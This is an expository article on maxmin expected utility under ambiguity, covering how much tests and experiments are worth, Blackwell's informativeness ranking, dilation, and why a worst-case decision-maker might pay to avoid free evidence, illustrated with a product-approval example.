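# Gathering information when judging by the worst case: maxmin decision-making under ambiguity

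## What does it mean to gather information while judging by the worst case?

Maxmin decision-making is a method of choosing between options when the available knowledge does not support a single probability for what will happen. The decision-maker considers a set of probabilities, finds each option's lowest expected payoff across that set, and chooses the option whose lowest expected payoff is highest. Textbooks mostly cover a single choice made with the information at hand, but people can often learn more before they choose. A regulator can ask for another drug trial, and a developer can run more tests on an AI system before releasing it. Someone who judges by the worst case then has to decide which evidence to collect and when to stop, and the answers can differ considerably from those that ordinary probability theory gives.

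### Risk, ambiguity and an urn

Decision theorists speak of risk when the odds are known, as with a fair coin. Ambiguity is uncertainty that the decision-maker does not reduce to a single probability. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) described situations in which reasonable people make deliberate, consistent choices that no assignment of probabilities fits. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) sets out his best-known example in detail. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow. The player has no information about the split, so there could be anywhere from 0 to 60 black balls. The player draws one ball and can bet on its colour.

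| Bet | Pays $100 if the ball is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | red | 1/3 |
| B | black | between 0 and 2/3 |
| C | red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 |
| D | black or yellow | 2/3 |

Most people prefer A to B, and D to C. Preferring A to B means treating red as more likely than black. Bets C and D both pay on yellow, so preferring D to C means treating black as more likely than red. No single probability distribution is consistent with both preferences. The player knows the odds in both A and D, and experimenters have found the same preference for known odds among students, actuaries and executives.

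### The maxmin rule

A simple explanation of these choices came from two economists, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*. The player has too little information to form one prior (a probability distribution held before seeing any evidence) and so treats a set of priors as possible. Being averse to uncertainty, the player values each bet at its minimum expected utility over that set. For an option a, a set of priors P, and a payoff u(a, s) in each state of the world s, this minimum is

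G(a) = min over p in P of Σₛ p(s) u(a, s)

and it will go by the name of the option's guarantee. Maxmin expected utility is the rule of choosing the option with the highest guarantee.

For the urn, P contains every distribution that gives red a probability of 1/3. If $100 counts as 1 and nothing as 0, bet A guarantees 1/3. Bet B guarantees 0, because one prior in P gives black a probability of 0. Bet C guarantees only 1/3, because another prior gives yellow a probability of 0. Bet D guarantees 2/3. A maxmin player therefore prefers A to B and D to C, as in the experiments. The worst prior changes with the bet being considered, so a maxmin player does not behave like someone with a single pessimistic prior.

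Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from conditions on preferences. Expected utility theory rests on an axiom of independence: if someone prefers f to g, they still prefer f after each is mixed with the same third option in the same proportion. Gilboa and Schmeidler kept this only for mixtures with a constant option, one that pays the same in every state. They added an axiom of uncertainty aversion, by which a person who is indifferent between two options finds a mixture of them at least as good as either, because the mixture can act as a hedge. For example, bet B and a bet on yellow each guarantee 0. If a fair coin decides which of them counts, the player has an even chance of the prize whether the ball is black or yellow, and the guarantee rises from 0 to 1/3.

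In a theorem published in its final form in 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that a person's preferences satisfy these two axioms, together with routine ones such as transitivity and continuity, exactly when the formula above reproduces them for some utility function and some closed, convex set of priors. (A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two priors in it.) The set is unique unless the person is indifferent between all options. If it contains only one prior, the rule is ordinary expected utility.

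In 1961 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa raised what became the standard objection to Ellsberg's players. He argued that someone who prefers A to B and D to C should presumably also prefer a coin toss between A and D to a coin toss between B and C. But the two coin tosses are equivalent, since both give an even chance of $100 whatever the colour of the ball. A defender of maxmin can answer that B and C hedge each other. Alone, they guarantee winning chances of 0 and 1/3, but a coin toss between them guarantees 1/2. Raiffa's argument assumes the independence axiom, which anyone who accepts hedging as a good reason has already given up. The theorem shows what each side is committed to, but not which side is right.

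The maxmin rule fails to describe some of the choices people make. Ellsberg expected many players to prefer an unknown chance of winning to a known chance of only 10 per cent, because they would hope the unknown chance was higher, and Machina and Siniscalchi list several experiments with similar results. A maxmin player who treats all the colours in an urn alike never has this preference. This is less of a problem when the rule is offered as advice.

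### Wald's older rule

By 1950 the statistician Abraham Wald had proposed a starker criterion, which does not use the probabilities of states. In the notation of Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, the planner chooses the action c that maximises the minimum over states s of the welfare w(c, s). (Leonard Savage's minimax regret, which Manski sets beside it, compares each payoff with the best one attainable in the same state.) If the states are the three colours, Wald's maximin cannot rank the urn bets, because each pays nothing on some colour. The player knows that a third of the balls are red, but the rule does not use this information. Maxmin expected utility does, so Manski places it between the case in which a planner has a complete subjective distribution and the case in which the planner has none.

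The two rules agree when the set of priors contains every distribution over the states. An expected payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs in each state, so it cannot fall below the lowest of them, and the prior that puts all its weight on the worst state reaches that lowest payoff. *Robust Asset-Liability Management* (2023) makes the same argument geometrically. It notes that expected payoff is linear in the prior, so its minimum over a convex set is reached at an extreme point. When the set contains every distribution, the extreme points are the priors that put all their weight on one state. For this reason, *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) calls Wald's criterion "maximally conservative".

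However, the values that Wald's rule gives depend heavily on what one lists as a state. Suppose the states are the 61 possible compositions of the urn, and the payoff of a bet in each state is the bet's chance of winning with that composition. Wald's rule then gives the four bets values of 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the same as maxmin expected utility. Gilboa and Schmeidler pointed out that their axioms supply a foundation for Wald's rule when the set of priors is read as the possible distributions in a statistical problem.

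### Approving a product

We will use a smaller example from here on. A decision-maker has to approve or refuse a product, which is either good or bad. Approving has a payoff of +1 if the product is good and −1 if it is bad. Refusing has a payoff of 0 either way, so it is the default action, meaning the option whose payoff is known without evidence. The decision-maker thinks the probability p that the product is good lies between 0.3 and 0.8 and is not willing to be more specific.

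The expected payoff of approval is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. Over the set, it ranges from −0.4 at p = 0.3 to 0.6 at p = 0.8. Approval guarantees −0.4 and refusal guarantees 0, so without evidence a maxmin decision-maker refuses. Approval has the higher expected payoff when p is above 0.5, which is more than half of the interval, but the decision depends only on the lower end. Tossing a coin between approving and refusing guarantees −0.2, which is still worse than refusing, because refusal has the same payoff in both states and so cannot hedge against approval's losses.

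Wald's rule also leads to refusal here, but it values approval at −1 instead of −0.4, so evidence must raise that value further before approval looks safe. The floor of 0.3 rules out near-certainty that the product is bad, which will matter a great deal for what tests can achieve.

Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025) note in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* that a larger set can mean that the decision-maker has less information, or that the decision-maker is more cautious. Either could explain the interval from 0.3 to 0.8 in the example. The decision-maker would lack information if, for instance, the share of comparable products that turned out well ranged from 30 to 80 per cent across past batches, and nobody knew which batch this product resembled.

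Or perhaps the decision-maker has a best estimate, 0.6, and follows a rule that Ellsberg suggested, which puts some weight on the expected payoff under the best estimate and the rest on the worst case. With a weight of one half on each, and every probability from 0 to 1 admitted in the worst-case part, approval is worth ½ × 0.2 + ½ × (−1) = −0.4. This equals the worst-case payoff over the interval from 0.3 to 0.8, because averaging 0.6 in equal parts with every number from 0 to 1 gives exactly that interval. Machina and Siniscalchi show that Ellsberg's rule is always maxmin expected utility with a suitably shrunken set of probabilities. Ellsberg described people who choose this way as acting conservatively without expecting the worst.

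An observer who sees only the choices cannot tell these two decision-makers apart, but evidence may affect them quite differently. The one who lacks knowledge can hope that testing will narrow the interval. The other's interval is wide partly as a policy of caution, and it is not obvious why data about the product should change that policy.

### Experiments and what they are worth

In this literature, an experiment is a source of evidence described by the probability of each signal in each state. For example, a good product might pass a test 80 per cent of the time and a bad one 20 per cent of the time. The states are "good" and "bad", the signals are "pass" and "fail", and the two percentages describe the experiment completely. The description doesn't include the prior, so two people who disagree about the product can still agree about the test. *Ambiguous Persuasion with Prior Ambiguity*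 (2025) uses this definition for people with maxmin preferences, and also allows for an ambiguous experiment, which is a set of such descriptions.

The benchmark for a test's value is its value to a Bayesian decision-maker with a single prior. Let V(p) be the highest expected payoff available at belief p. In the example, V(p) is the larger of 0 and 2p − 1. After a signal, the decision-maker revises p by Bayes' rule. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) defines the value of information in general as the average of V over the revised beliefs, minus V at the original belief.

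At p = 0.5, for instance, the decision-maker expects a payoff of 0 without the test. A pass, which happens half the time, raises the probability of "good" to 0.8, which makes approval worth 0.6. A fail lowers it to 0.2, so the decision-maker refuses and gets 0. The average is 0.3, which is the value of the test. *Modeling information acquisition* (2025) explains that this gain comes entirely from fitting the action to the signal. The gain can never be negative, because a Bayesian can always ignore the signal and act as before. The price of the test, in the same units, is subtracted from the gain, so a Bayesian would pay up to 0.3.

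The test's value depends on the prior. At p = 0.3 the test is worth only 0.1. At p = 0.8 it is worth nothing, because even after a fail the probability of "good" is 0.5, so approving is still no worse than refusing. A decision-maker who holds all the priors from 0.3 to 0.8 therefore gets a range of values for the test rather than a single one.

For a maxmin decision-maker, the natural counterpart is the amount by which seeing the experiment's result before acting raises the best attainable guarantee. When the set contains only one prior, this equals the Bayesian value, and *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) makes the same point about a closely related definition. A Bayesian does equally well by planning in advance what to do after a pass and after a fail, or by waiting for the result and then deciding. With a set of priors, the two approaches can differ, because the worst prior for the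 whole plan need not be the worst prior once the result is known. The value of the test can therefore depend on whether the decision-maker can commit in advance to a response to each signal.

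## What is an experiment worth to a maxmin decision-maker who can commit to a plan?

The simplest case is a decision-maker who can commit to a plan, which fixes an action for every possible signal. A plan has an expected payoff under each prior, so it has a guarantee in the same way that an action does. If the experiment gives signal x with probability E(x | s) in state s, the guarantee of a plan f over the set of priors P is

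G(f) = min over p in P of Σₛ p(s) Σₓ E(x | s) u(f(x), s)

The value of an experiment is the highest guarantee any plan gives with it, minus the highest guarantee available without it. Çelen (2012), in *Informativeness of experiments for MEU*, judged experiments by the guarantee of the best plan (MEU stands for maxmin expected utility). With commitment, the value can't be negative because the decision-maker can plan to ignore the signal, and the same is true for a Bayesian.

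### The approval example with a test

In the approval example, p lies between 0.3 and 0.8, and the test passes 80 per cent of good products and 20 per cent of bad ones. Without randomisation, the decision-maker has four plans. One is to approve only after a pass, which gains 1 on each good product that passes and loses 1 on each bad one that passes, so the expected payoff is 0.8p − 0.2(1 − p) = p − 0.2.

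| Plan | Expected payoff | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse whatever the result | 0 | 0 |
| Approve whatever the result | 2p − 1 | −0.4 |
| Approve only after a pass | p − 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Approve only after a fail | p − 0.8 | −0.5 |

Randomising between plans doesn't help, because every plan that sometimes approves has its worst case at p = 0.3, and at that prior no plan does better than approving only after a pass. Approving everything at p = 0.3 gains 0.3 from good products and loses 0.7 on bad ones, while approving only after a pass gains 0.24 and loses 0.14. The test therefore raises the best guarantee from 0 to 0.1, and the decision-maker would pay up to 0.1 for it. This result depends on the lower end of the interval. If it were 0.2 or less, the plan could not guarantee more than 0 and the test would be worthless.

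### The lowest Bayesian payoff

We can also get 0.1 by calculating the most a Bayesian with each prior in the set could earn with the test, then taking the lowest of these payoffs. For a Bayesian with a prior p between 0.3 and 0.8, it is optimal to approve only after a pass, which earns p − 0.2. The lowest payoff is therefore 0.1, at p = 0.3.

The two calculations agree because of the minimax theorem:

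max over f of (min over p of payoff) = min over p of (max over f of payoff)

The left side is the maxmin problem, in which the decision-maker chooses a plan and then faces the worst prior for it. The right side reverses the order, so the decision-maker chooses the best plan for a prior that is already fixed. The theorem applies when the expected payoff is linear in the plan and in the prior, and the sets of plans and priors are closed, bounded and convex. The set of plans is convex only if the decision-maker may randomise.

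Randomisation matters in other problems. Suppose someone guesses whether the product is good or bad, and wins 1 for a correct guess. If the probability p that it is good lies between 0.3 and 0.8, guessing "good" guarantees 0.3 and guessing "bad" guarantees 0.2. The lowest Bayesian payoff is 0.5, at p = 0.5, and the guesser can guarantee that much only by tossing a coin.

The theorem concerns the payoff with the test, not the gain from having it. In the approval example, the smallest Bayesian gain is 0, at p = 0.8, but the test is worth 0.1 to the maxmin decision-maker, who compares the worst case with the test to the worst case without it. Still, the test's value to the maxmin decision-maker cannot exceed the largest Bayesian gain. A Bayesian who holds the prior that is worst without the test starts from the maxmin decision-maker's guarantee. With the test, this Bayesian earns at least the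 new guarantee, so their gain is at least as large as the maxmin decision-maker's.

### Blackwell's theorem

Some experiments are better than others whatever the decision. The statistician David Blackwell identified exactly when this is true in papers published in 1951 and 1953. His theorem uses garblings. A garbling is a version of an experiment with added noise that does not depend on the state.

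Suppose a clerk records the results of the 80 per cent test and, at random, writes down the wrong result one time in twelve. A good product gets a recorded pass with probability 0.8 × 11/12 + 0.2 × 1/12 = 0.75, and a bad one with probability 0.25. The records amount to a 75 per cent test, which is a garbling of the 80 per cent test. At p = 0.3 in the approval example, it guarantees p − 0.25 = 0.05. If the clerk gets one result in six wrong, the records amount to a 70 per cent test, which is worth nothing to this decision-maker.

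Blackwell's theorem, as de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021), in *Robust Merging of Information*, set it out, states that three conditions are equivalent for any two experiments A and B:

- A is at least as valuable as B to a Bayesian in every decision problem.
- B is a garbling of A.
- Whatever the available actions, any pattern of behaviour that someone can achieve with B, they can also achieve with A. (A pattern of behaviour gives the probability of each action in each state.)

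Many pairs of experiments are unranked because neither is a garbling of the other. For example, suppose one test passes every good product and 40 per cent of bad ones, while another passes 60 per cent of good products and no bad ones. In the approval example, the first test guarantees 0.02 and the second 0.18. If approving a good product had a payoff of 4 instead of 1, the guarantees would be 0.92 and 0.72, and the first test would be better.

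### Does the ranking survive ambiguity?

Çelen showed that Blackwell's theorem still holds when decision-makers are maxmin rather than Bayesian. Li and Zhou (2016), in *Blackwell's informativeness ranking with uncertainty-averse preferences*, extended it to a much larger family of preferences, those of people who like to hedge and who prefer a plan that does better in every state. The family includes maxmin expected utility. It also includes variational preferences, under which the decision-maker considers every prior but adds a penalty that makes less plausible ones count for less.

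Both extensions assume that the ambiguity is only about the state, and that everyone knows the probability of each signal in each state. Li and Zhou give the example of a firm that surveys customers about a new product. The manager doesn't know whether 10 or 20 per cent of the population like it, and may be unable to put a probability on either. But given either figure, the number of favourable answers in a random sample follows a known distribution.

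The clerk example shows why a garbled test can't be worth more than the original. Suppose someone has a good plan for the 75 per cent test. A person with the 80 per cent test can copy it by using a random device to misread each result with probability one in twelve, then following the same plan. In each state, both people take each action with the same probability, so they have the same expected payoff under every prior and therefore the same guarantee. The 80 per cent test allows every pattern of behaviour that the 75 per cent test does, along with some others, so its best guarantee is at least as high.

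This half of the proof would work for almost any way of ranking plans by their results in each state. The other half must show that if B is not a garbling of A, then B is worth more in some decision problem. Li and Zhou construct such a problem geometrically, and this step needs two further conditions. First, the set must contain a prior that gives every state a positive probability, since someone who is certain of the state has no use for any experiment. Second, the decision-maker must like hedges. An optimist who admits every prior and judges each plan by its best case would value all experiments equally, because in the best case even an uninformed choice turns out to be right.

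The copying argument also depends on commitment. It compares whole plans chosen in advance, and a decision-maker who reconsiders after seeing the signal may not carry out the copied plan. Li and Zhou note that their results do not hold in general without commitment, although for maxmin they hold if the set of priors is rectangular for both experiments. Heyen and Wiesenfarth (2015), in a paper also titled *Informativeness of experiments for MEU*, objected that Çelen's framework leads to dynamic inconsistency. The problem doesn't arise in the approval example. After a pass, the revised probability of "good" is at least 0.63 under every prior in the set, so the decision-maker still wants to approve. After a fail, it is at most 0.5 under every prior, and refusing is still best.

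### Does more information bring diminishing returns?

Economists usually expect the first units of a good to be worth the most. In 1984 Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that information can be an exception, because a little of it may not change any decision. The approval example shows the same pattern. If the test is right with probability q for both good and bad products, approving only after a pass guarantees q − 0.7. Raising the test's accuracy from 50 to 70 per cent adds nothing, and each percentage point after that adds 0.01.

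Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, argues that this depends on how one measures the amount of information and on who designs the experiment. He measures the amount by how far, on average, the experiment moves beliefs away from a prior. One such measure is the expected fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. A maxmin decision-maker has no single prior, so Whitmeyer fixes a reference prior only to measure information. For each amount of information, he gives the decision-maker the most useful experiment of that size. He proves that the best guarantee is concave in the amount of information, meaning that each extra unit adds no more than the one before.

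It follows that if information has any value in a problem, even a tiny amount can be valuable. In the approval example, a test that is right 51 per cent of the time is worthless, but an experiment that reveals the truth 5 per cent of the time and otherwise reveals nothing has some value. Approving only when the experiment reveals a good product has an expected payoff of 0.05p, which is at least 0.015.

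In the proof, a coin toss decides whether to run the best experiment for a small amount of information or the best one for a large amount. The amount of information is then at most halfway between the two. The decision-maker sees which experiment was run and follows the plan made for it. The resulting guarantee is at least the average of the two original guarantees, because a single prior now has to be the worst case for both plans together. As Whitmeyer notes, this makes the tendency towards concavity even stronger for a maxmin decision-maker than for a Bayesian.

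The result holds only if the decision-maker is free to choose the experiment. Whitmeyer also considers a Bayesian who receives the least useful experiment of each size, and finds that small amounts of information then have no value for almost every prior. Small improvements may also have no value to someone who can only make an existing test gradually more accurate, as the 70 per cent threshold shows.

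### When the data determine the set of priors

So far the decision-maker has seen one signal about one product. Rosenthal (2025), in *Prior-Free Blackwell*, studies a decision-maker who observes the entire distribution of signals, as a regulator with records of many products might. The decision-maker keeps only the distributions over states that could have produced the observed signal distribution, and chooses the action with the best guarantee over them.

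Suppose the regulator has to approve or refuse a whole class of products and has run the 80 per cent test on a very large number of them. If the share of good products is p, the share that passes is 0.2 + 0.6p. A pass rate of 56 per cent means that p, previously known only to lie between 0.3 and 0.8, is exactly 0.6, so approval is worth 0.2 per product. A 51 per cent test would do equally well, since its pass rate of 0.49 + 0.02p also determines p.

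Rosenthal ranks experiment A as at least as informative as experiment B if A can separate any two distributions over states that B can separate. In matrix terms, the null space of A lies inside the null space of B. This condition holds whenever B is a garbling of A, but it also ranks pairs that Blackwell's theorem leaves unranked. One of Rosenthal's examples compares two experiments on three states. One experiment is noisy, but its signal distribution determines the probabilities of all three states. The other reveals only whether the state is the first one, but does so without error. Either could be more useful to someone who sees a single signal, but the noisy experiment is always at least as good for someone who sees the full signal distribution.

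Rosenthal's model assumes away sampling error, which distorts the estimate of p more when the test is weak. If the observed pass rate is off by one percentage point, the estimate is off by less than 0.02 with the 80 per cent test and by 0.5 with the 51 per cent test.

### Tests with uncertain error rates

People often don't know exactly how reliable a test is. Wang (2023), in *Essays on Decision Theory and Information Economics*, ranks experiments whose reliability is uncertain in this way. The decision-maker has a single prior over the states that affect payoffs and can commit to a plan, but faces ambiguity about the probabilities in the experiment.

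Wang shows that a test can be more informative than another under every possibility about how it works without being better. For example, suppose a perfectly accurate test has two lights, but nobody knows which one means "good". Under either labelling the test reveals the truth, so it is more informative than a 90 per cent accurate test with clear labels. But a decision-maker who has no idea which light is which learns nothing from it.

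Once probabilities are assigned to the possible versions of a test, the versions can be averaged into one ordinary experiment. Wang finds that test A is better than test B for every decision-maker in a very broad class exactly when A's average is at least as informative as B's for every assignment of probabilities, a condition he calls prior-by-prior dominance. The class includes Bayesians and decision-makers described by nearly all the standard models of ambiguity. The unlabelled test fails the condition because its average is pure noise when the two labellings have equal weights.

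Maxmin decision-makers can rank more pairs of experiments. Suppose one infection test has false positive and false negative rates anywhere between 0 and 2 per cent, and another has rates of exactly 1 per cent. A Bayesian who believes the first test's error rates are below 1 per cent would choose it. A decision-maker who judges by the worst version always finds the second at least as good, since the first might have error rates of 2 per cent. In general, such a decision-maker finds test A at least as good as test B in every problem exactly when every version of A, and every average of its versions, is at least as informative as some version of B or some average of B's versions. Wang leaves open whether prior-by-prior dominance is still sufficient when the prior over states is ambiguous too.

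*Value of Partial Information* (Eichberger and Pasichnichenko, 2025) also studies signals that people only partly understand, but it replaces the worst case with a kind of average over what is possible. Its decision-maker chooses an action after seeing the signal instead of committing to a plan. Information can then have a negative value, depending on the decision-maker's attitude to ambiguity.

### Several sources with unknown correlation

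Even when people know each test's error rates, they may not know how often two tests make the same mistake. De Oliveira and colleagues give the example of molecular and antigen tests for COVID-19, for which there was little data on correlation. They consider a decision-maker with one prior who treats every correlation consistent with the known error rates as possible and chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected payoff. They prove that when there are only two states and two actions, an optimal plan is to use the best single test and ignore the rest, even if they are free.

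Suppose the regulator has two 80 per cent tests of the same product and that p = 0.3, the worst prior for any plan that sometimes approves.

| Plan | Payoff if errors are independent | Payoff under the worst correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Follow one test, ignore the other | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Approve only if both pass | 0.164 | 0.04 |
| Approve if either passes | 0.036 | −0.04 |

If the errors are independent, requiring two passes is clearly the best of these plans. But the two tests might wrongly pass the same bad products, so the second catches none of the first one's mistakes. They might also wrongly fail different good products, so 40 per cent of good products fail at least one test. If both happen, the plan earns only 0.04. No plan can guarantee more than 0.10, because the second test might always repeat the first one's result and so add nothing.

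The argument is harder when the two tests differ and neither is a garbling of the other. De Oliveira and colleagues plot each plan as a point whose coordinates are the probabilities of taking one of the two actions in each state. In the approval example, these are the chances of approving a good product and a bad one. Each test makes a region of points attainable. Under the worst correlation, someone who sees both results can attain only the smallest convex region containing both of these regions. The expected payoff is linear in the two probabilities, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of that region, and every corner is attainable with one test alone.

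The result does not extend to every problem. In another example, an investor can buy either, both or neither of two assets, for a total of four actions. Each asset does well in a different state, and each of two sources is better suited to a different asset. Using only one source earns at most 2.3. Deciding on each asset by its own source earns 2.6 however the sources are correlated, because the total is a sum of two payoffs that each depend on only one source. With two states and n actions, a decision-maker never needs more than n − 1 sources. A single source is again sufficient in any two-state problem if it is more informative per observation than the others and each source supplies enough independent observations.

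With three states, combining sources can help even when there are only two actions. Suppose one source shows whether the state is the first, another shows whether it is the third, and acting is the better choice in those two states but not in the second. Only someone who consults both sources can make the better choice in all three states.

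## Why would anyone refuse free evidence?

Someone who can commit to a plan never loses by seeing the result of an experiment, but most people cannot commit. They see the result, revise their beliefs and then do whatever looks best. A Bayesian expects the same payoff with or without commitment, but a maxmin decision-maker may expect less without it, and will sometimes pay to avoid free evidence.

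### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a Bayesian can never expect to lose by looking at free evidence before choosing. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, notes that Savage had shown the same in 1954. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds earlier versions in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

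The proof is short. Let f(j, k) be the probability of signal k multiplied by the expected payoff of action j after that signal. Someone who doesn't look has to take one action whatever the signal would have been, so the most they can expect is the largest total Σₖ f(j, k) for a single j. Someone who looks can pick the best j for each k. The theorem is the inequality between the two:

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

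In the approval example with p = 0.5 and the 80 per cent test, f is 0.3 for approving after a pass, −0.3 for approving after a fail, and 0 for refusing in either case. Looking at the test is therefore worth 0.3, compared with 0 for not looking. This result holds only in expectation, so a Bayesian can still be unlucky, for instance when a good product fails the test.

The theorem assumes that the person has a single prior, maximises expected payoff and revises beliefs by Bayes' rule. Graves extended it to people who are unsure what they have observed and revise their beliefs by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rule. The evidence must also be free in the strict sense that looking at it does not change what any outcome is worth. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, give the example of learning who the murderer is before reading *Murder on the Orient Express*. Learning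 this costs no money, but it makes the book less enjoyable.

Another assumption is that the signals divide the possible states into groups that do not overlap, so that people know exactly what they have learned. In *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, Ye describes a case where this fails. An unmarked clock has one hand, which points to one of four positions, and a glance rules out only the position opposite the true one. A Bayesian is offered two bets, one on the hand being at an even position and one on it being at an odd position. Each wins $0.40 or loses $0.60, so without looking the Bayesian refuses both. If the hand is at 1, a glance leaves positions 4, 1 and 2. Two of these are even, so the Bayesian bets on even and loses. A glance leads to the wrong bet at every other position too, so looking guarantees a loss.

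### How evidence can widen an interval

A maxmin decision-maker has a set of priors and needs a rule for revising it. Under prior-by-prior updating, the decision-maker applies Bayes' rule to every prior in the set and keeps all the results. In the approval example, the interval initially runs from 0.3 to 0.8. It narrows to 0.63 to 0.94 after a pass and to 0.10 to 0.50 after a fail.

Evidence can also have the opposite effect. Suppose X is the toss of a fair coin and Y is an independent event whose probability q lies between 0.3 and 0.7. A third event, Z, occurs if the coin lands heads and Y occurs, or if the coin lands tails and Y does not. The probability of Z is ½q + ½(1 − q), which is ½ for every q. A bet that pays 1.2 if Z occurs and loses 1 otherwise therefore has an expected payoff of 0.1 under every prior, so a maxmin decision-maker accepts it.

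Now suppose the decision-maker sees the coin before deciding. If it lands heads, a bet on Z is a bet on Y, which might have a probability of only 0.3. The guarantee is 0.3 × 1.2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.34, so the decision-maker refuses. If it lands tails, a bet on Z is a bet against Y, which also wins with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, so the decision-maker refuses again.

Statisticians call this dilation. The probability of Z starts as an exact number and becomes an interval whichever way the coin lands. The decision-maker knows in advance that they will refuse the bet and get 0 if they look, while not looking leaves them with a bet worth 0.1, so it is worth paying up to 0.1 not to look.

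### Where Good's proof breaks down

| Action | Guarantee after heads | Guarantee after tails | Average of the two | Guarantee before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on Z | −0.34 | −0.34 | −0.34 | 0.1 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Good's proof assumes that an action's value before the evidence equals the average of its values after each signal. This is true of expected payoffs under a single prior but false of guarantees, as the first row of the table shows. The inequality still holds for the averages. Taking the better action after each signal gives 0, which is at least as high as either figure in the "average" column. But someone who doesn't look at the evidence gets a figure from the last column, which can be higher.

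The gap appears because the worst prior changes with the result, from q = 0.3 after heads to q = 0.7 after tails. Before the toss, a single prior has to be the worst case for both results together, and no value of q is bad for both. In general, a plan's guarantee is at least as high as the average of its guarantees after each signal, and often higher.

Ye recounts a more general explanation by the economist Peter Wakker, which traces the problem to the independence axiom. The maxmin rule satisfies this axiom only for mixtures with a constant option. In the example, the decision-maker would rather bet after both results than only after tails, since the first plan guarantees 0.1 and the second −0.17. After seeing heads, however, they would rather refuse the bet. Anyone who has both preferences and expects to act on the later one will want to avoid learning how the coin landed. Such a person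 is dynamically inconsistent, meaning that they judge one plan best beforehand but prefer another when the time comes to carry it out.

A decision-maker who can commit to betting regardless of what the coin shows keeps the guarantee of 0.1, so they have no reason to avoid looking. With commitment, the value of seeing the coin is exactly 0. If q is ½, the coin carries no information about Z, so no plan can guarantee more than 0.1.

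### What can someone without commitment do?

One answer is to keep to the original plan without any outside force, which philosophers call resolute choice. Ye proves that this restores the value of evidence. A more informative experiment makes more patterns of behaviour available, and the extra options do not harm someone who is certain to carry out whichever plan looked best at the start. The argument only requires that adding options never makes a rejected option acceptable, so it covers most alternatives to expected utility.

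A resolute person has to act against their current judgement. After seeing heads, they must take a bet they now value at −0.34, because of a calculation they made before the toss. Critics such as the philosopher Patrick Maher consider this irrational. Defenders, including Edward McClennen and David Gauthier, reply that it is odd to approve of a plan for what to do after heads and then abandon it merely because the coin landed heads. Ye suggests that the dispute may depend on whether a person is a single agent over time or a series of agents with separate interests.

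Consistent planning is the opposite policy, which the economist Marciano Siniscalchi has developed for decisions under ambiguity. The decision-maker predicts what their later selves will do and chooses the best plan that those selves will carry out. Bradley and Steele, who call this sophisticated choice, compare it to Odysseus having himself tied to the mast because he knows what he will do when he hears the sirens. A consistent planner never makes a plan they will later abandon, but gives up the value of free evidence. If avoiding the coin costs 0.05, a consistent planner pays and ends up with 0.05, while a resolute person looks at the coin for free, bets anyway and keeps 0.1. The same conflict can return after every observation when someone samples repeatedly.

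The other main response is to enlarge the set of priors until it is "rectangular". *Partially Identified Ambiguity* describes this method, which Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider introduced in 2003. A set is rectangular if it contains every prior that combines a belief it allows about the signal with any belief it allows after each possible signal. The set in the coin example isn't rectangular, because q has to be the same after heads as after tails. Making it rectangular means adding the missing combinations, including a prior under which Y has a probability of 0.3 after heads and 0.7 after tails.

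With the larger set, the bet has a guarantee of −0.34 both before and after the toss, so the decision-maker refuses it from the start and looking at the coin changes nothing. Plans and later choices now agree, which also makes rectangular sets convenient for studying how long people should sample. But the decision-maker has had to discard their knowledge that Y is independent of the coin and that Z has a probability of ½. They now refuse a bet that was favourable under every prior they originally held.

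The larger set also depends on the order in which information arrives. If the decision-maker sees Y first instead of the coin, the probability of Z stays at ½ and there is no need to enlarge the set. So two people with the same knowledge would use different sets, and choose differently on the same bet, because they expected to learn different things first. This is hard to accept if the set is supposed to describe what someone knows, but less troubling if it is a tool for making consistent choices.

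These options underlie Heyen and Wiesenfarth's objection to Çelen's way of valuing an experiment by the best plan made in advance. They argue that it contradicts recursive utility, which calculates a plan's value today from its values after each signal. In the coin example, Çelen's method values the decision at 0.1 when the decision-maker can see the coin, but the best available guarantee after either result is 0. Heyen and Wiesenfarth therefore propose a recursive definition that avoids dynamic inconsistency. Their objection has force against someone who will decide again after the signal, but much less against an organisation that can fix its decision rule in advance and has to follow it.

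### Is it irrational to avoid free evidence?

*Is Ignorance Bliss?*, a 2008 paper by Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld, includes a problem much like the coin example. People with sets of priors can end up paying to remain ignorant. This could mean that something is wrong with sets of priors, with the maxmin rule, or with the belief that evidence is always worth having. Seidenfeld has argued that minimising the worst-case loss is the wrong standard.

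Grünwald and Halpern (2004), in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, argue that it is sometimes better to ignore evidence. They imagine a doctor who must decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis, and who learns the patient's address. The doctor knows how common each disease is overall, but not whether or how this varies between neighbourhoods. Suppose a third of such patients have tuberculosis and the doctor only has to name the disease. A doctor who ignores the address names flu and is wrong a third of the time. A doctor who updates prior by prior finds that, whatever the address, the probability of tuberculosis could now be anything from 0 to 1. Tossing a coin then gives the best guarantee, but it is wrong half the time. Ignoring the address does better whatever the true relationship between address and disease.

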